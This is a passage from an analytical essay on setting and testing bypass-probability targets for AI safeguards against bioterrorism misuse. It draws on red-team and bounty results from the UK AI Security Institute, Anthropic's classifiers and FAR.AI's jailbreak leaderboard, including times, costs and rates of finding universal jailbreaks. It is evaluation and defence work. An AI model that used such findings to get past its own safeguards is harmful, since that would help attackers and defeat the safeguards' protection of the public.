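Some critics think this approach is wrong for terrorism, however carefully an analyst handles the averages. Terrorists can study the defences before deciding whether and how to attack, so the probability of an attack depends partly on what the defender does. The US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment in a 2008 report subtitled *A Call for Change*, and Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox published *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* in 2011.

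In the basic equation, this makes the attempt rate a function of the bypass probability. If a(b) is the number of attempts when safeguards fail with probability b, the added toll becomes:

**extra deaths a year = a(b) × (p₀ + b × u) × D − a(0) × p₀ × D**

Suppose the invented example has ten attempts a year if the safeguards always work and 20 if they never do, with the number rising linearly in between. At b = 1%, there are 10.1 attempts a year, and the added toll is about two deaths. One comes from helping the original attackers, as before, and the other from the extra attempts, which would sometimes succeed even without the model's help. To keep the added toll at one death, b* has to fall from 1% to 0.5%.

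Attackers may react much more sharply than this, because they do not know b and will judge by what they hear. Suppose that attempts stay at ten a year until a universal jailbreak becomes public, then jump to 100 for that year. Counting attackers in years without a public jailbreak would not reveal this jump. A jailbreak year would cause 1,900 extra deaths, instead of 100 with a fixed attempt rate. If b is the chance of such a year, b* falls to about 0.05%, making the target 19 times stricter.

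Attackers can also switch methods. For example, five of the ten attackers might want a biological weapon, which with help would add ten deaths per attempt, while the other five want a chemical weapon, which would add one. If the safeguards fail against 0.1% of the first group and 10% of the second, the added toll is 0.55 deaths a year. If the first group learns that the safeguards are weaker for chemical weapons and switches to those, the toll rises to 1.0. A developer relying on last year's mix of attackers would not realize that its comfortable margin had disappeared.

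Righetti's AI scenario doubles the rate of trying, which allows for some response, but this is a single increase estimated for a model without safeguards. It doesn't show how many people would try if b were 1% or 10%. One of his reviewers considered raising the rate but decided any number would be too speculative, and two others raised the same point. Another expected attempts to increase in every group, and most among science graduates.

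### Estimates that experience cannot check

Another objection is that nobody can find out whether the estimates are right. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, pointed out that past events do little to test predictions about something as rare as bioterrorism. Righetti's baseline interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. The chance of no such epidemic in 30 years is 99.4% at the bottom of that range and 66% at the top. Thirty years without one are therefore only 1.5 times as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest, which is 70 times larger.

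Records of failed attempts are more informative, because attempts are more common than epidemics, but many are missing. Past forecasts don't inspire much confidence either. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Neither an attack nor the absence of one could have proved that forecast wrong. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism from similar models. Multiplying the same factors did not settle their disagreement, because each could choose different values for them.

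A target of 0.83% suggests far more knowledge than anyone has when it is derived from inputs like these. The second digit is meaningless, and even the first is doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. It published them so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree.

Multiplication can also bias an estimate downwards. Righetti warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many steps and give each step too low a probability because they forget that the earlier steps have already succeeded. An attacker who has made a virus is probably more careful and determined than the average person who tries to make one. If someone estimates four successive steps at 25% each when the right figure is 50%, the product is 16 times too low. Asking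 only for the total avoids this error but hides the reasoning, so Righetti asked for both the step probabilities and the total. Several reviewers gave a total that differed from what their own factors implied.

### The case for estimating anyway

Defenders of terrorism risk assessment accept much of this criticism. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Barry Ezell and colleagues (2010) responded to the dispute over the government's assessment by arguing that no single method was likely to be enough, which leaves room for probabilities alongside models of how attackers choose. Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn called expert judgement "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. They favoured a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which a written account of the threat accompanies the numbers.

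Righetti followed similar advice from this literature. He kept the model to six factors, explained each in prose, asked people with opposing views to review it and put a version online where readers can enter their own values. He also admits that some of the uncertainty may be irreducible. This openness is a good answer to the charge of false precision, because readers can see how wide the intervals are and which guess produced them. It is less effective against Brown and Cox's objection because the model still assumes a fixed attempt rate.

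A better reply to the critics is to estimate how attackers respond and include that estimate, as in the equation for a(b). The estimate will be poor, but leaving the response out amounts to assuming it is zero. The critics' argument is strongest against a developer who calculates b* once from past records and then treats it as settled.

The other difficulty for the critics is that a developer who refuses to estimate the number of attackers still makes an assumption about it. On Righetti's central values, each yearly attempt corresponds to roughly 9,000 added deaths a year if the model gives unrestricted help. (Multiplying the central values of all his factors gives about 24,300 added deaths a year, and dividing by the 2.6 attempts a year without AI gives about 9,200. The earlier figure of 22,500 used his simulated chances of an epidemic, which are slightly lower. The result includes the extra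 people who try because AI is available.) Safeguards that fail against 1% of attackers then keep the toll under 100 deaths only if there are no more than 1.1 attempts a year:

**largest acceptable attempt rate = 100 / (0.01 × 9,000) = 1.1 a year**

A developer that releases such a model with these safeguards, and says that a hundred deaths a year would be too many, is betting that the true number of attackers is below 1.1 a year. Writing the bet down lets people with more information object, though it doesn't improve the estimate. It also gives experts an easier question, because many who could not say how many attackers there are could say whether more than one a year would surprise them.

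### Limits relative to the baseline

The 10% limit on added risk gives b* = 0.1/(m − 1), which does not include the attempt rate. The rate drops out completely only if AI changes nothing except the attackers' chance of success and the analyst knows the mix of attackers.

Righetti assumes that AI also attracts more attackers. On his central values, AI would multiply the number of capable attackers by 4.2 if it attracted no new ones, and b* would be 3.1%. He assumes that attempts by graduates and people without science degrees double, which raises the multiple to 7 and lowers b* to 1.7%. If their attempts rose tenfold instead, the multiple would be 29 and b* would be 0.36%. b* therefore depends on how many attackers AI attracts, although the original number of attackers still cancels in all these cases.

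The mix of attackers matters because AI improves some groups' chances more than others'. Biologists' laboratory success doubles, while graduates' rises elevenfold. If the biologists' rate of trying is at the top of his interval, at 3 per million a year, they dominate the baseline, AI multiplies the total by only 2.7 and b* is 6%. If their rate is at the bottom, at 0.03 per million, AI multiplies the total by 17 and b* is 0.6%. That is a tenfold change in b*, whereas a target based on a fixed number of deaths would change by a factor of only 2.4. A relative limit cancels errors that affect all groups equally, such as police records that miss nine plots in ten, but it can make the target more sensitive to an error about one group.

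Uncertainty about attacker numbers affects comparisons between safeguards less than it affects the target. If two classifiers cost the same and block the same number of legitimate users, the one with half the bypass probability would result in half as many added deaths, whether there are three attackers or three thousand. Its advantage is larger if the lower probability also discourages some people from trying. A developer needs the attacker count to decide how much to pay for better safeguards, or whether any available safeguards are good enough.

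### When the attacker count changes the decision

Even a very uncertain count can be enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. If b* is above 100%, the model meets the limit without safeguards. If b* is too small for any developer to show that its model meets it, safeguards alone cannot justify a release. The table uses the figure of 9,000 added deaths per yearly attempt and assumes, for illustration, that 0.1% is the smallest bypass probability anyone can demonstrate.

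| Attempts a year without AI | T = 1 death a year | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 11% | No safeguards needed | No safeguards needed |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% | No safeguards needed |
| 1 | Safeguards not enough | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 10 | Safeguards not enough | Safeguards not enough | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | Safeguards not enough | Safeguards not enough | Safeguards not enough | 0.11% |
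| **Does the decision change between 0.26 and 26 attempts?** | **No** | **Yes, at about 1** | **Yes, at about 11** | **Only the strength required** |

The last row allows for a tenfold error either way around the 2.6 attempts a year that follow from Righetti's central values. A government that tolerates one death a year does not need a better count, because safeguards are not enough even at 0.26 attempts a year. It would have to reduce the added risk in some other way. Righetti mentions filtering a model's training data and giving different users different levels of access. Filtering makes the model less helpful to everyone, while controlled access reduces the number of attackers who can seek its help. The government could also require better screening of DNA orders, so that fewer attackers could use what they learn.

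At a tolerance of 1,000 deaths a year, safeguards are necessary and achievable across the whole range of attacker numbers. The target still varies from 43% to 0.43%, so the number of attackers affects how much a developer has to spend but not whether it can release the model.

The count is decisive between those cases. With a tolerance of 100 deaths a year, safeguards can keep the risk within the limit only if there are fewer than about 11 attempts a year. An intelligence agency would therefore need to tell the government only whether the number was above or below 11. It would not have to produce an estimate, and it could keep its evidence secret.

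The kind of attacker matters as well as the number. On the same central values, each science graduate who tries in a year adds about 27,000 expected deaths once unrestricted help is available, compared with about 2,500 for a person without a science degree. The agency should treat one extra graduate a year as seriously as 11 extra people without science degrees. This difference can't be seen from a single total, such as 2.6 attempts a year, especially since two of the 2.6 come from the group that adds the fewest expected deaths per person.

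An analyst can work out what such information is worth by replacing the fixed limit with a value per death. Suppose a developer must choose between safeguards that fail against 10% of attackers and stricter ones that fail against 1%. The stricter safeguards cost society an extra $5 billion a year, mostly in lost work by legitimate scientists. The added risk with unrestricted help is equally likely to be 1,200, 12,000 or 120,000 deaths a year. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the stricter safeguards would prevent additional harm worth about $0.9 billion, $9 billion or $95 billion a year.

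Without further information, the developer should choose the stricter safeguards, because their average benefit is about $35 billion. If it could learn the true number of attackers first, it would change its decision only in the lowest case, where it would save about $4 billion. That case has a probability of one in three, so the information is worth about $1.4 billion a year. If the stricter safeguards cost only $500 million, the information would be worth nothing, because the safeguards would be worth buying in all three cases.

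In this example, the developer protects against the worst case until it learns more, so better information saves money rather than lives. If it planned around the lowest estimate instead, it would choose the weaker safeguards, and the same information would prevent up to 10,800 deaths a year.

Such information may not exist. Righetti expects the rate of trying to be harder to narrow down than his other factors, and he doubts that future work will reduce the uncertainty much. Even government agencies with secret records of past plots cannot observe people who would try only if a capable model were available. An agency could still watch for signs that the rate was rising, such as more people asking models for this kind of help. A developer could agree in advance to tighten its target if that happened. Developers see those requests before any government does, so some of the most useful evidence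 about attacker numbers is probably in their records of blocked conversations and banned accounts.

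## Whether tests can show that a target is met

A single good jailbreak can show that safeguards miss a target, but showing that they meet it takes far more testing than developers and outside evaluators have reported so far. If every tester fails, the safeguards may be strong, or there may have been too few testers.

### The rule of three

Suppose that m testers try to get past the safeguards independently of one another, each for as long as an attacker would, and all of them fail. If the bypass probability is b, the chance of this result is (1 − b)^m. The usual convention rules out any b that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest b that remains solves (1 − b)^m = 0.05, which for small b gives:

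**b ≤ 3 / m, with 95% confidence**

This is known as the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, b could still be 3%.

The table applies the rule to the targets derived earlier from Righetti's estimates. It assumes that each trial takes 160 hours (a month of full-time work), the least effort that Righetti counts as an attempt.

| Criterion | b* | Clean trials needed | Hours of testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
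| 10% of baseline risk | 1 in 60 | 180 | 29,000 |
| 100 deaths a year | 1 in 120 | 360 | 58,000 |
| British anchor, slope −1, at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 death a year | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 | 5.8 million |
| British anchor, slope −2, at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 860 million |

At an assumed $100 an hour, 360 trials would cost about $6 million, which a leading AI company could afford. The 27,000 trials would cost $430 million, and the 5.4 million trials would occupy 430,000 people for a year.

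Even 360 trials are enough only if nobody gets through. If one tester succeeds, the developer needs about 570 trials to support the same claim. Safeguards that only just meet the target will almost certainly fail the test. The chance of 360 trials without a success is 5% if b is exactly 1 in 120, 22% if b is half that, and 74% if b is a tenth of 1 in 120. In practice, a developer has to build safeguards several times better than the target to prove that they meet it.

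### Testers who share techniques

Automated attacks would make thousands of trials practical, but a thousand runs of one program do not represent a thousand attackers. If the program doesn't include a method that works, every run fails for the same reason. Human testers' failures are also related, though less strongly, because they read the same forums and papers.

Statisticians allow for such overlap with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the research non-profit FAR.AI, use one to avoid counting ten variations of a jailbreak as ten discoveries. They measure how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks has in common. If all trials count equally and the average overlap between two of them is ρ, their formula reduces to:

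**effective trials = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

FAR.AI applies the correction to successful jailbreaks. The table below applies it to failed attempts, which gives only a rough guide but shows how quickly the evidence weakens.

| Overlap ρ | 360 clean trials count as | Upper limit on b | Lowest limit that any number of trials could give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 360 | 0.83% | No floor |
| 0.1% | 265 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
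| 1% | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 26% | 26% |

With an overlap of 1%, a million testers provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, so the developer could never demonstrate a b of 0.83%. That would require an overlap below about 0.3%. Recruiting testers with different backgrounds and keeping them from sharing their findings would therefore help more than adding people to an existing team.

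### How long experts take

Government testers have mostly reported how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the older model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique still worked. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

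The times also depend on the subject and the company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Davies, a member of the institute's team, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biology but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric".

These figures estimate how long safeguards delay an expert, which is one of the inputs to the bypass probability, b. They do not give b itself, because each is a single observation. A second team might have needed two hours or 40. For attackers as skilled as the institute's staff and willing to work for a month, b was effectively 100% on every system tested. Most attackers are less skilled, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. If a novice took 40 times as long, seven hours would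 become 280, or just under two months of full-time work. In the earlier invented example for converting effort into b, a two-month delay gave a b of 25% to 37.5%.

The fortyfold increase also comes from comparing two models, so it is little evidence of how the next one will perform. More capable models are not automatically more resistant. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards.

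Later evidence suggests that some companies have gone much further. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic and outside testers, including the American government and the UK institute, attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Those hours are a total for many people, whereas the seven hours was the time to one success, so the two figures cannot be put on the same trend line. If the total was 3,000 hours, it amounts to 19 month-long trials. Nineteen trials without a success are compatible with a b of up to about 15%, even if all the testers worked independently and on the same subject.

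### What bounty hunters find

Anthropic has published more detailed results from programmes that pay outsiders to break its classifiers. It introduced the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, after thousands of hours of red-teaming with promising results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) further tested its own implementation of that design and compared it with three successors. Testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of the questions at least half as well as a model without safeguards, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

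| System | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the original design. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version, only one high-risk attack succeeded, and it took 30 hours to find. The production version refused only one in 2,000 ordinary queries, so its greater robustness did not come from blocking more legitimate users.

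The ranking is less certain than it looks. If the production version were no better than the original design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The two versions are also harder to compare because Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards by the time testers attacked the production version.

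Cunningham and colleagues estimate how many attacks testers find per query, which is useful for comparing classifiers but doesn't give a rate per attacker. The 1,736 hours of testing are more informative, since they amount to about 11 month-long trials. Testers found no universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on b is about 24%, or about 36% if the one high-risk attack counts as a bypass. Neither limit is close to the loosest target in the table of required trials. Real attackers may also need dozens of answers rather than eight.

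Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. When a test finds no jailbreak, the rule of three therefore limits b only for people like those in the test.

### Searching a large set of known techniques

FAR.AI measures robustness by the cost of searching for jailbreaks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tested these jailbreaks on four leading models, using 360 harmful requests split equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

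| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-designed jailbreaks | Average cost per universal jailbreak in the random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two weaker models, this is enough to reject any of the targets above in the domains where jailbreaks worked. An attacker with similar tools who tried random combinations would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 46 attempts on Grok 4.5 and within 165 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Account bans might stop some attackers first, but FAR.AI's cost formula does not include them.

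The clean results are much harder to interpret because, by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the random combinations could still be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The 500 expert designs provide less evidence than 500 independently chosen designs would, because one person chose them all. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which it considers particularly effective against well-defended models.

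FAR.AI estimates that using its method to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. It classes anything above $5,000 as strong. But Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice allows a budget of up to $30,000, so a novice might be able to afford the attack. The estimate also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and building it might be a bigger obstacle than paying to run it.

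FAR.AI's cost estimates show no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, including the two weak ones. But human reviewers found that the automated graders had missed a third of the successful answers in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. Missed answers cannot fully explain the result, because the same graders recognised ten universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. The reviewers' check also covered only 60 successful biology answers, so the true miss rate could be from 23% to 46%. Still, the test may have been least sensitive in biology, the domain that matters most for epidemics.

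FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overlooks this gap when it describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working "across every domain we tested". The technical report requires success in only one domain, and it lists no successes in biology for Grok 4.5.

### Testing one layer at a time

Developers could reach stricter targets with fewer trials by testing layers of safeguards separately. Suppose an attacker must get past two layers, and each stops all but 1 in 95. Together they would let through about 1 in 9,000. Showing this for each layer takes 285 clean trials, or 570 in total instead of 27,000. (Two separate 95% limits give at least 90% confidence in the product.)

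The saving shrinks if the two layers fail on the same attacks, as the defences discussed earlier did. Cunningham and colleagues found that an external classifier's errors were less correlated with those of a detector reading the model's internal activity than with those of a second external classifier, so combining different kinds of layer should reduce the problem.

To measure how much the two layers' weaknesses overlap, a developer could switch off the second layer, collect jailbreaks that beat the first, and test how many also beat the second. But the developer would need 285 sufficiently different jailbreaks that beat the first layer, and attackers who know about both layers can design jailbreaks to beat both from the start. The method probably works best for ruling out a serious overlap.

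### Testers and real attackers

Paid testers are better at jailbreaking than most people who would attempt mass killing. Anthropic also gives them sample questions with the grading criteria and does not charge them for using the model. A real attacker has none of this help and risks being reported to the police. A test with experts will therefore overstate b for a novice working alone.

Other differences make the tests overestimate jailbreak resistance. Testers are few, stop when the contract ends, and stay within the law. They also report what they find to the developer, while someone on a public forum may share a jailbreak with every potential attacker, including novices who may be able to copy one they could never invent. Attack techniques also improve. Davies said that in two years of testing, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time the defences got better.

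A developer can account for differences in skill by testing each group of attackers separately and weighting the results by the group's share of attackers. Suppose that 99% of attackers are novices with a b of 0.1% and 1% are skilled jailbreakers with a b of 50%. The overall b is then about 0.6%, and about five-sixths of it comes from the skilled 1%. Testing either group alone would give the wrong figure. The developer would need good estimates of both the skilled jailbreakers' success rate and their share of attackers, and nobody has measured that share.

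Jailbreak sharing is the more serious problem for epidemics. Most attackers in Righetti's model are novices, so their access to help probably depends more on whether a working jailbreak is public while they are trying than on their own skill. Separate novice trials before release can't measure this, however many are run.

### Evidence after release

Once a model is public, a developer can watch for jailbreaks instead of predicting them. But observing attackers directly would take too long. At about five attempts a year to cause an epidemic, observing 360 attempts would take 72 years, even if the developer could identify them all.

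Counting public jailbreaks is faster, but a short record is weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported six months without a highly effective public jailbreak. By the rule of three, which also applies to events over time, that record is compatible with up to six a year. If a limit of 100 deaths a year allows three days of exposure, the developer would have to fix each of the six within half a day. After three years without such a jailbreak, the upper limit would fall to one a year, but by then the developer would have replaced the model and its safeguards several times. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* already describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer than the versions FAR.AI attacked.

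The count depends on complete and accurate reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to tell the company. Attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret. Some public claims are also exaggerated. Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker posted an alleged bypass, but VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* found no confirmed universal jailbreak in the available record.

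A confirmed jailbreak after release is more informative than another month without one, because it shows what the earlier tests missed. The fault may lie outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs could let attackers bypass the safeguards, so testers have to attack the complete system as users will encounter it.

### Grades instead of probabilities

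Nobody can measure a b of 1 in 9,000, so evaluators report other measures. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", which is how much a model's safety score falls when testers add publicly known jailbreaks. This compares performance on prompts, so it has the same weakness as the attack success rate. Evaluators also define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests in a domain, while Anthropic's bounty programme required half the normal detail on all eight questions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic is working on a standard definition with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

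The definition is part of Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which rates each one from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers may raise the score calculated from the scale's four criteria, for instance if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

A grade describes a jailbreak that someone has found, while b is the chance that an attacker gets help. The two could be connected by adding up the exposure from all jailbreaks over a year:

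**b ≈ sum of (share of the year it works × share of attackers who can use it × share of the withheld help it gives)**

Suppose that a critical jailbreak gives every attacker all the withheld help, and that each lower grade of jailbreak is worth a fixed fraction of the grade above. If no other jailbreak is available and help is worth the same on any day, a b* of 0.83% then determines how many days a year a jailbreak of a given grade can be available without missing the target.

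| Grade | Each level 3 times worse | 5 times worse | 10 times worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| High | 9 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Medium | 27 days | 76 days | 304 days |
| Low | 82 days | All year | All year |

Anthropic describes each level as several times worse than the one below, which fits any of these columns, so the company would have to choose a number before it could use the grades to enforce a target. It would also need a similar scale for biology, since the current draft covers only cyberattacks.

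The scale's comparison with existing tools is harder to reconcile with b*. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would score zero today, because any scanner can detect the flaw. This scoring makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if the existing tools include competitors' poorly protected models, the baseline changes as those models do. To enforce a limit on added deaths, the developer would have to grade each jailbreak against the fixed baseline described earlier, a world without AI models.
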